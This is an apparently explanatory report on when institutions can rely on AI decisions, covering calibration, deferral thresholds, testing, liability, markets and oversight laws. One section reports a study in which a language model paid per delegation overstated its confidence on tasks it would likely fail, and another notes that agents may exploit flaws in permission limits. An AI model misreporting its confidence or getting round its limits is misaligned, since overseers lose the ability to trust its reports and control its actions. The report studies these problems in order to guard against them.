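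Staff or software must be able to recognise the class before the AI decides, as they can with "claims for operations", because the form shows what the claim is for. "Difficult claims" is unsuitable if nobody can tell which ones were difficult until they have gone wrong. The test cases should be a random sample of those that arrive, and whoever supplies the correct answers should do so before seeing the AI's answers. It also helps to record how much harm each error would have done.

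The share of tasks an agent completes doesn't fully measure its reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published in early 2026 by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, scores reliability separately from accuracy, based on four things: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes to the task, fails predictably, and avoids severe failures. The researchers found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. Newer models may have changed that, but an institution can run the same checks on its own tasks.

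A confidence figure can come from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, from how often repeated attempts agree, or from a second model trained to predict errors. These figures are often too high, but the institution can correct them using past cases with known answers. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant chosen to fit those cases. If the constant is 2, a confidence of 95 percent becomes 81 percent.

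A correction that is right overall can still be wrong for a particular class of decisions. Suppose an insurer's AI assigns 95 percent confidence to its decisions on both knee operations and transplants, and the insurer sees ten knee claims for every transplant claim. If the AI is right on 97 percent of the knee claims and 75 percent of the transplant claims, it is right 95 percent of the time overall, so its confidence looks calibrated. An insurer that relied on that confidence would wrongly decide a quarter of its transplant claims.

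Good calibration isn't enough by itself. An AI that is right on 93 percent of claims and reports 93 percent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors.

### When should the AI pass a case to a person?

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Suppose the AI's decision on a claim has a calibrated probability p of being right, and a wrong decision costs L. Acting on the decision has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Referring the claim to a person has an expected loss of E, which includes their pay and the cost of their own mistakes. The insurer has already paid for the AI's answer, so that cost is the same either way. The AI should decide when

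(1 − p) × L < E

which rearranges to

p > 1 − E / L

When the insurer handles a claim for an operation, an error costs 10,000 dollars and referring the claim to a handler costs an expected 560 dollars, so the AI should decide the claim only when it is at least about 94.4 percent likely to be right.

Earlier, the same figure was the average accuracy the AI needed to match the handler. Chow's rule applies it to each claim rather than to the average, so an AI that averages 93 percent accuracy can still decide many claims.

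Since E includes the handler's errors, the threshold also equals the handler's accuracy, 95 percent, minus C_human / L. It is 83 percent when an error costs 500 dollars, and it rises towards 95 percent as the stakes increase, but never exceeds it. A 99 percent threshold would send many claims to people who are more likely than the AI to get them wrong. A higher threshold makes sense if the AI's mistakes cost more than the handler's. If the AI's mistakes cost 20,000 dollars on average and the handler's still cost 10,000, the threshold is 97.2 percent.

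### The curve of error against coverage

Suppose that out of 1,000 claims for operations, the AI is 99 percent confident on 600, 97 percent on 200, 88 percent on 100 and 54 percent on the last 100. If these figures are calibrated, the AI gets 93 percent right overall, as before. The insurer can choose how confident the AI must be to decide a claim.

| Lowest confidence at which the AI decides | Coverage | Error rate on the AI's claims | Expected loss per claim, in dollars |
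|---|---|---|---|
| Handler decides everything | 0% | – | 560 |
| 99% | 60% | 1.0% | 285 |
| 97% | 80% | 1.5% | 233 |
| 88% | 90% | 2.7% | 297 |
| AI decides everything | 100% | 7.0% | 701 |

The second and third columns give the curve of error against coverage. As the AI handles more claims, they include ones where its confidence is lower, so its error rate rises. The best coverage is 80 percent, because confidence on the next group of claims is below Chow's threshold. The loss at that coverage is 233 dollars a claim, compared with 391 dollars in the earlier example where a reviewer checked every decision and caught half the errors.

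A limit on the AI's average error rate can lead to the wrong level of coverage. Requiring an error rate below 5 percent would allow 90 percent coverage, because the 600 easy claims bring down the average despite the 100 doubtful ones. But the insurer would lose 64 dollars more per claim than at 80 percent coverage.

The system with the higher average accuracy can also have the less useful curve. An AI that was right on 94 percent of claims but equally confident about all of them would have a flat curve. Chow's rule would refer every claim to the handler, so this AI would be worth nothing to the insurer, despite its better average.

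### Learning to defer

In the table, handlers are equally accurate on every claim, but they may struggle with the same ones as the AI. Suppose handlers get 98.75 percent right on the 800 claims where the AI is most confident, but only 80 percent on the other 200. They still average 95 percent overall, but referring an easy claim now costs 185 dollars on average and referring a hard one costs 2,060.

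The insurer should now send the claims at 97 percent confidence to handlers, who are better than the AI at deciding them, and let the AI decide the claims at 88 percent, where it is better than the handlers. No single threshold on the AI's confidence would divide the claims this way.

Methods for finding such divisions are known as "learning to defer". They train a system on past decisions to predict whether the AI or the person would do better on each case, rather than only whether the AI is likely to be right. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed one in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The main obstacle is that the institution needs records of how its own staff decided similar cases, with reliable data on the outcomes. If it has these records, it can at least measure how accurate its staff are on the cases the AI refers to them, rather than assume they do as well as usual.

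### How much testing is enough?

A clean test result shows less than people tend to think. If a system's true error rate is p, it gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, an institution can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. It needs about 30,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

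A single error in the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error.

The trials must also be independent and come from the class in question, so an insurer that wanted the same assurance for ten classes would need 30,000 trials for each.

Testing for ordinary errors is often manageable. In the insurer's case, Chow's rule requires the AI's error rate on a group of claims to be below 5.6 percent, and showing this takes just over 50 trials without an error. Rare disasters are harder to test for, because an institution may never see enough cases to prove a system safe by counting errors. It then has to limit the damage instead, for example by capping how much the AI can pay out on one claim.

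### Automating financial questions

This evidence can take considerable resources to gather, as a recent experiment shows. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a workflow in which one model answers a question, a second scores the answer and gives feedback, and the first tries again, up to ten times. They ran it on 8,495 questions about financial reports, such as how fast a company's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked.

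Repeated attempts raised accuracy from 54 percent in the first round to 89 percent in the tenth. The researchers wanted at most 5 percent of the answers released without human review to be wrong, so they couldn't release every answer. They had to set a minimum score for release and a limit on the number of attempts.

Trusting answers that keep getting high scores from the second model worked poorly. Requiring three or five high scores in a row either let the AI release 77 to 87 percent of answers, with error rates of 5.7 to 8.2 percent, or let it release at most 1.3 percent.

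Cho and Sun instead used correct answers to test 30 candidate rules, and approved a rule only when the evidence showed an error rate below 5 percent. Their procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of choosing a rule that exceeds this limit, even if the second model's scores are inaccurate.

| Answers checked in advance | Average share of questions automated | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|
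| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The AI was the same in every row, but the researchers more often had enough evidence to use it when they checked more answers. They repeated each test 30 times. With 1,000 checked answers, they approved no rule in 27 of the 30 attempts. In the other three, they approved a rule that released only answers with the top score, which automated a quarter of the questions. With 5,000 checked answers, they approved that rule in 29 attempts.

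A thousand checks may be too few for a 5 percent limit, because they were spread across the candidate rules, and only checks of answers that a rule would release count as evidence about it. The required number also depends on how far the true error rate is below the limit. Halving that margin roughly quadruples the number of checks. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a margin of 5 percentage points required 600 checks and a margin of 1 point required 16,300. They prove that no procedure can avoid this relationship by running the AI more times, because extra runs show how often answers pass the second model, but not whether a person would accept them.

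On a harder set of 1,676 questions, the best rule had an error rate of 1.5 percent, but 800 checks were never enough to approve it under the 5 percent limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 10 percent, they approved it in 22 of 30 attempts. An institution with a 5 percent limit and 800 checks would therefore reject a rule that meets the limit, because it doesn't yet have enough evidence to show this.

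In place of experts, this study used the dataset's answers, which the researchers corrected with the help of an AI coding tool. Real experts would sometimes disagree, and their time would be the main expense, since producing and scoring nearly 89,000 AI answers cost about $317.

### When conditions change

A threshold's reliability depends on the tests used to set it. Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that the questions and both models stay as they were in the pilot. The guarantee no longer applies if the developer updates a model or customers start sending a different kind of question.

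The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the AI decides. Suppose the insurer's AI decides 800 claims a day and staff recheck 2 percent of them, or 160 claims over ten days. At the original error rate of 1.5 percent, they would expect two or three errors. If the rate jumped to 10 percent, they would expect 16 and would almost certainly notice. But a rise to 3 percent would produce only about five, which could easily be chance. Detecting a slow decline therefore takes a larger sample or more time.

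The sample should include claims on which the AI was very confident, because nobody otherwise checks them, and if conditions change, the AI's accuracy may fall while its confidence stays high. The AI should also keep running in the background on claims that go to people, because an upgrade can shrink the share worth leaving to people, as the fact-checking researchers predicted for a stronger model.

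An institution can avoid some of this work by staying on one version of the model and retesting before each upgrade. This doesn't protect it from changes in the cases, such as new billing codes or a different mix of patients.

### When people carry beliefs from one task to another

In many offices, staff decide for themselves when to rely on an AI, based on impressions formed on other work. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI system to correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed between tasks. On each item, participants chose whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own.

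People expected the AI to be 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate at the start of a task for every 10 points more accurate they believed it was at the end of the previous one. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was right 95 percent of the time would expect it to be 9 to 12 points more accurate at travel planning than someone who believed it was right 65 percent of the time. These beliefs were the main influence on whether people relied on the AI.

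Some carry-over of trust from one task to another is reasonable, since a model that is good at one task is often good at others. It does more harm because people are slow to correct it. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. If they then see it get five out of ten right, they should lower their estimate to 70 percent. Someone who adjusts half as much would lower it only to 80 percent.

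An institution can counter people's tendency to carry trust in an AI from one task to another by showing them its measured accuracy on the current task, especially when they switch tasks. In high-stakes work, it is probably safer to build the required accuracy threshold into the software, so that people's impression of the AI's grammar doesn't affect whether it decides a medical claim.

### When people can't tell the cases apart

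Accurate reliability figures for each class of case don't help if users can't tell which class a case belongs to. A driver deciding whether to switch on a self-driving system may not know about a hidden driveway around the next bend, and so can only compare their own driving with the system's average over all the roads that look like this one.

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that developers building an AI for people in this position should make it good at the kinds of case where people will hand over the decision, even if this lowers its overall accuracy.

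Made-up numbers can illustrate their example of an AI that books flights. Half of a user's trips are personal and half are for business. Alone, the user chooses well on 85 percent of personal trips and 90 percent of business trips. The first version of the AI chooses well on 84 percent of both, so the user never uses it and averages 87.5 percent. The developer then gives up some performance on business trips to improve on personal ones, and the new version chooses well on 95 percent of personal trips and 50 percent of business trips. Its overall accuracy has fallen from 84 to 72.5 percent, but the user now hands over only the personal trips, and the two together average 92.5 percent.

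Finding the best design is hard in general because each change to the AI can alter which cases people hand over, and therefore what the AI should be good at. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large version of it in a reasonable time. In their simulations, repeatedly redesigning the AI around the cases people handed over often produced a good system, though not always the best one.

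The method depends on users knowing when to make a decision themselves. Someone who had good results with personal trips might let the new version book their business travel, where it fails half the time. A developer who specialises an AI in this way should have it refuse the work it is now bad at. Where the AI can detect something the user can't, such as an unusual pattern in market prices, it may also be better for the software to apply the threshold and pass the case back to the user.

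### When a system gains by overstating its confidence

All of these methods are harder to use if the AI, or the company behind it, benefits when people rely on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself, using a threshold of the same form as Chow's. She sees how well the agent does on a task only if she delegates it.

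Honest reporting can't last in this model. If the user believes that every report is honest, she blames bad luck when the agent reports high confidence and fails. The agent can then exaggerate without damaging its reputation, which gives it a reason to start. How much it exaggerates depends on how much it values future fees and how much trust it could lose.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence on easy tasks.

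The model also answered real maths questions, for which it had to estimate its own chances of being right. Without the incentive, it was already overconfident, averaging 82 percent confidence and 73 percent accuracy, and the incentive doubled that gap. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time without the incentive and 74 percent with it. If an error costs 10,000 dollars, acting on a claim at 74 percent accuracy has an expected loss of 2,600 dollars, compared with 560 dollars for referring it to a handler.

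Correcting the figures solves only part of the problem. An institution can learn that "90 percent" from this model means 74 percent. But the incentive also made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The difference in average confidence between them fell from 28.5 percentage points to 13.9, and rescaling the figures cannot restore the lost information. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the reports in the first experiment eliminated 68 percent of a trusting user's potential gain from delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could have recovered less than a third of that loss.

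These results come from a two-round game with simulated users and an explicit incentive, so they don't show that commercial systems exaggerate this much. But a system could exaggerate without its developer intending it, since training a model to please users can also teach it to sound more confident than it should.

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true belief. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An AI with a 70 percent chance of being right can expect a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70 percent and about 0.27 if it reports 95 percent. But if it also earns a fee whenever someone relies on it, a large enough fee outweighs the extra penalty. The institution would have to remove the fee as well, for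 example by paying the vendor the same amount whether the AI decides a case or refers it.

Feedback to users can also help. Arghal and colleagues cite a pilot study by Doula and colleagues with 180 participants. People accepted wrong advice without checking it about half as often when they were told after each item whether the AI had been right and their own decisions were scored.

An institution can also take its confidence figures from an independent source, such as its own record of how often similar answers were right. Cho and Sun's procedure works this way, and can approve a rule safely even if the confidence scores are inflated. It can't protect against a system that behaves differently after the pilot. To guard against that, the institution has to record the AI's stated confidence and the result for every audited case, and rely on the AI less if its confident answers start to fail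 more often than they did in testing.

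## Why do incentives and liability lead to too much or too little reliance?

The people who decide whether to rely on an AI system rarely bear all the consequences of its mistakes. A claims handler who lets an AI decide a claim saves herself work, but the insurer pays if the decision is wrong. A doctor may overrule an AI to avoid a lawsuit as well as to help the patient. Both may rely on the system too much or too little even if they know exactly how reliable it is.

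### When the worker saves the effort and the institution pays for the errors

Huang and colleagues study this conflict with their model, in which a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. Her choice depends on how much effort the task takes her by hand and how well she can spot the AI's errors.

In the paper's main example, the worker gains 8 units when a task succeeds and loses 6 when it fails. The institution gains 14 and loses 12, and it bears 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker gets 75 percent of tasks right by hand. The AI gets 65 percent right and costs nothing to run.

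Take a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that a task takes her 2.5 units of effort, and suppose she has almost no ability to spot the AI's errors. Her payoff from working by hand is

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0

and her payoff from delegating is

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

She therefore delegates. The institution's payoff was

0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 12 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75

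and it falls to

0.65 × 14 − 0.35 × 12 = 4.9

She has judged the AI correctly, and delegating is still worth it to her because she loses 1.4 units from its lower accuracy but saves 2.5 units of effort. The institution loses 2.6 units from the same drop in accuracy and saves only 0.75, so her delegating leaves it worse off.

The paper's formulas give different results for workers with other abilities.

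| Worker | Her best choice | Her payoff by hand and with AI | Institution's payoff by hand and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency 0.5, catches no errors | Delegate without checking | 2.0 and 3.1 | 6.75 and 4.9 |
| Efficiency 0.5, catches 58% of errors | Delegate and check | 2.0 and 4.0 | 6.75 and 8.5 |
| Efficiency 0.9, would catch 47% of errors | Work by hand | 4.0 and 3.9 | 7.35 and 7.8 |

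The worker in the last row relies on the AI too little. The institution would gain if she delegated the task to the AI and checked its output, but she works so quickly by hand that checking is more trouble for her than doing the task herself.

Small differences in efficiency can also cause the model's sudden switches. A worker who can't spot errors delegates whenever a task would take her more than 1.4 units of effort, which happens when her efficiency is below 0.72. Two workers with efficiencies of 0.73 and 0.71 are almost equally good by hand, but the first does every task herself and the second delegates them all. The institution's payoff is 7.1 from the first and 4.9 from the second. Huang and colleagues also test a version in which each extra task is more trouble to delegate than the last, and there the switch is more gradual.

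A better AI can make the institution worse off for the same reason. Suppose a worker has an efficiency of 0.8 and can't spot errors. When the AI is right 65 percent of the time, she works by hand and the institution's payoff is 7.2. If an upgrade raises the AI's accuracy to 70 percent, delegating becomes worthwhile for her and the institution's payoff falls to 6.2. The payoff doesn't return to 7.2 until the AI's accuracy reaches about 74 percent. But if the institution employs the worker in the table's first row, the same upgrade raises its payoff from 4.9 to 6.2, because she was already delegating. Before upgrading, an institution should therefore ask how much more accurate the AI will be and who will start using it or stop checking it.

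### Can the institution change these incentives?

Huang and colleagues test several remedies. Training workers to spot errors usually helps more than training them to work faster, if both cost the same. Giving the worker one unit of the institution's benefit as a bonus for success has mixed effects. This bonus doesn't change what the worker in the first row does. The institution would have to give her 11 of the 14 units it gains from each success to get her to go back to working by hand. Bonuses tailored to each worker do better, but that version of the model also assumes the institution benefits directly from having more motivated staff.

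Punishing failure can be just as impractical. To stop this worker from delegating, the institution would have to raise her loss for a failed task from 6 to more than 17. Working by hand would then have a negative payoff, so she would be better off quitting.

The institution can also reward checking that it can observe, for example through software that records which documents a reviewer opens. In the model, a reward that offset a fifth of the effort of checking led more workers to check and reduced the range of workers whose performance the AI made worse. Such a reward doesn't help people who can't find errors even when they try. A larger one might even encourage them to check superficially just to earn it, so it would be safer to reward workers for the errors they catch, including errors planted to test them.

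These figures illustrate the model and don't describe a real workplace. Huang and colleagues also show how an institution could estimate the model's parameters, using records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 45 percent of cases when working alone and 40 percent when using the AI. The AI alone matched them in 37 percent. The researchers infer that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. But they estimate how much the clinician cares about errors by assuming the clinician already checks the ideal amount, and they choose the institution's stakes themselves. The exercise therefore can't show whether radiologists behave as the model predicts.

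### Blame for following the AI and for ignoring it

Professional liability makes the person using the AI bear more of the loss, but whether they are liable depends on what a court thinks of their decision. A patient's lawyer can ask a doctor why she departed from normal practice on a computer's advice if the advice was wrong, or why she ignored the advice if it was correct.

In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that doctors could miss out on the benefits of AI because they fear being blamed for following it. Malpractice law tends to favour the standard treatment, but much of the promise of medical AI is that it could recommend something different for an unusual patient.

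In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how jurors judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice. About 2,000 American adults acted as jurors, and each read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. The jurors then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023.

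| Dose the physician gave | Did the AI recommend it? | Average rating, 2020 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, jurors rated a physician 1.22 points higher when the AI supported the dose she gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by only 0.68 points. A physician who received unusual advice therefore couldn't protect herself by rejecting it and giving the standard dose. Jurors judged her, if anything, slightly more harshly than a physician who followed the advice.

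The pattern was the same in 2023, but the effects were much smaller. The AI's support made a difference of 0.42 points, about a third as much as before, and there was no longer a significant difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Different people took part, so this doesn't show that attitudes changed.

The results also don't depend entirely on lay jurors. In Germany, courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed 248 German physicians. When the AI recommended standard care, the respondents gave an average rating of 6.03 to a physician who accepted the advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it.

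Radiologists face a similar risk when they disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 56 percent when the case didn't mention AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

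Taken at face value, these figures mean that a missed bleed carries more legal risk for a radiologist who uses AI if the AI finds more than about a quarter of the bleeds she misses. A good AI would probably find more than that, but she should also miss fewer bleeds with its help.

The radiologist therefore has a reason to agree with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. If it flags a bleed that she can't see, ordering another scan has little downside for her, and a patient is much less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan than over a missed bleed. But if she agrees with every flag, she no longer filters out false alarms, which is one of the main reasons for having her review the AI's findings.

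Hospitals may be able to reduce this pressure by measuring their AI system's error rates, which could help them defend their radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is almost perfect unless someone tells them about its errors.

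A radiologist's liability can also depend on when they look at the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who read a scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent found the radiologist at fault after a single reading and 53 percent after two. Reading twice takes longer, but forming an opinion before seeing the AI's can also improve accuracy, so the legal incentive is useful here.

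All of these participants read short descriptions and decided alone, without hearing competing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although the verdict each side expects affects the settlement. Because the patient was harmed in every version, the experiments can't show how AI changes the total number of lawsuits. A doctor who follows a good AI may face fewer lawsuits mainly because fewer of her patients are harmed.

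### When jurors blame the machine

A company that deploys an AI has the right incentive to make it safe only if the company pays for the harm its carelessness causes. This is harder to ensure when jurors blame the AI itself, because an AI isn't a legal person and can't pay damages.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

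Some of the AI's share of the blame shifted to the user or the victim, rather than to the company, in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI. The range is wide because there are several reasonable ways to count a shift.

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror first assigns half the fault to the company and half to the AI. The juror then learns that the AI can't be at fault, and moves 30 percentage points of the AI's share to the company and 20 to the victim. In most American states, the company would owe $80,000. But a few states still use a rule called contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. In those states, the company would have little financial reason to fix its AI.

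Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect all the damages owed from any one defendant at fault. This would help when the blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim, whose own share of the blame still reduces the damages.

Juries might respond to a stricter rule by changing how they assign fault. In a test of this, participants saw how their fault percentages would translate into money. Few responded by moving a party across a legal threshold, which suggests the rule could work as intended, at least in cases like these.

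### When sellers know more than buyers

Institutions can also rely on AI too much or too little because they can't tell good systems from bad ones. Vendors usually know more about their systems' weaknesses and have little reason to disclose them. George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

Suppose half of the diagnostic systems on the market are good. A good system is worth 100,000 dollars a year to a hospital and costs its vendor 70,000 to supply. A bad one is worth 20,000 and costs 10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 60,000 dollars. The vendors of good systems can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, and hospitals that would have benefited from a good system can't buy one.

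If four fifths of the systems are good, the average value rises to 84,000 dollars. Good vendors can then stay in business, but one hospital in five pays a high price for a bad system and may rely on it as if it were good. The lack of information that causes over-reliance in this market is the same one that causes under-reliance in the other.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a small market of this kind. Over ten rounds, participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, and the quality of its data affected how well it would work on new cases. Depending on their group, participants saw neither score, only the accuracy score, or both.

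When participants saw neither score, they delegated too little if lemons were rare and too much if lemons were common. Seeing only the accuracy score helped them avoid lemons well enough to offset a doubling of the number on the market. It didn't make them delegate more often, so the benefit came from choosing better systems.

Full information didn't fix under-reliance. In the market with the most lemons, participants who saw both scores were good at avoiding the lemons. But they delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, and lost around 20 percent compared with delegating everything. They may have disliked the risk or wanted to make the decisions themselves. A hospital's purchasing department should be more systematic, but the hospital's doctors may still decline to use a good system it buys.

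Buyers can overcome some of the secrecy by asking vendors to pay for errors. Suppose an insurer demands 2,000 dollars for every wrong decision. A vendor whose AI is wrong on 1.5 percent of claims can expect to pay 30 dollars a claim, while one whose AI is wrong on 7 percent can expect to pay 140. The first vendor can accept these terms at a price that would lose the second money, so a vendor's willingness to accept them gives the insurer evidence of the AI's accuracy that a sales presentation doesn't.

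### Laws that require human oversight

Governments have responded to these problems partly by requiring people to oversee AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

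Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

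In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for US federal agencies' use of high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, which include testing a system before use, monitoring it, training its operators, providing human oversight and giving people a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply.

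Under the OMB memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. But an agency could also use these grounds to argue for waiving a safeguard it finds inconvenient. The memorandum doesn't bind private hospitals or insurers.

### Can people do what these laws ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, so the many policies that rely on them to do so can't provide the protection they are meant to.

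Green argues that such a policy can be worse than useless. Because a person is supposed to be watching, an agency may adopt a flawed algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

He would instead require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the evidence and reject the proposal.

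The best reply to Green is that there are other reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe several, such as explaining a decision to the person it affects or keeping a service running when the software fails. Someone who has lost a disability benefit may need to tell an official about a fact that the form had no space for. Even if the official is less accurate than the algorithm on average, she can help because she now has information the algorithm didn't have.

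This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions and appeals, but it doesn't justify relying on reviewers to catch errors they can't see. Article 14 partly answers Green's objection by making developers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee. But telling overseers about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since trained physicians have still followed planted mistakes.

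Green's argument doesn't imply that every reviewer will fail. His proposal would allow human oversight wherever an agency had evidence that it worked, and an agency could gather that evidence by measuring the share of errors its reviewers catch. If they caught only a tenth of the serious errors, the agency would have little excuse for blaming them for the ones they missed.

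## How do organisations balance distrust of AI agents against productivity?

A reviewer can stop a wrong decision only if she sees it before it takes effect. This is easy to arrange when an AI system only makes recommendations, because nothing happens until a person acts on them. An AI agent, however, can act directly, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. If an insurer asks an agent to remove duplicate records from its claims database, the agent might delete 400 genuine claims in the third of thirty steps and base the remaining 27 steps on the result. A reviewer who reads only the final report would find the error too late to prevent the deletion or the steps that relied on it.

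### Limiting what an agent can do

With agents, the main limit on reliance is therefore what they have permission to do. If a fault makes every action wrong, the most an organisation can lose is

largest loss from one action × number of actions before someone stops the agent

Suppose the insurer's agent can pay claims of up to 1,000 dollars and makes 200 payments a day, and staff review the payments every Friday. A fault could cost 1 million dollars before anyone notices. Either checking every day or lowering the payment limit to 200 dollars would cut this to 200,000 dollars. The daily check takes staff time, while the lower limit sends every claim above 200 dollars to a person. The insurer can calculate these losses without knowing how often the agent fails, which helps when failures are too rare to test for.

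The calculation assumes that the agent can't get around its limits. Telling an agent not to pay claims above 1,000 dollars doesn't stop it from doing so. The payment system has to refuse the transaction, and even then the agent may find a flaw in the software that enforces the rule.

Organisations usually combine several restrictions, and each has its own price.

| Restriction | How it limits harm | What it costs |
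|---|---|---|
| Tiers by stakes | Agents work freely on minor tasks and under supervision on serious ones | Staff must sort the tasks, and a minor task in the wrong tier loses most of the time saved |
| Restricted permissions | The agent can't reach money, data or systems outside its job | It can't finish some tasks |
| Approval before irreversible steps | A person sees the step before it takes effect | Staff time, and delay while the agent waits |
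| Staged deployment | Only a few users or cases are exposed to early faults | Everyone else gets the benefit later |
| Logging | Staff can trace what went wrong and often undo it | Someone, or some software, has to read the logs |
| Pauses | The agent does no further harm while people fix it | All of its output until it restarts |

Having a person approve every action an agent takes is slow. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals take more than eight hours, which may be longer than doing the work by hand.

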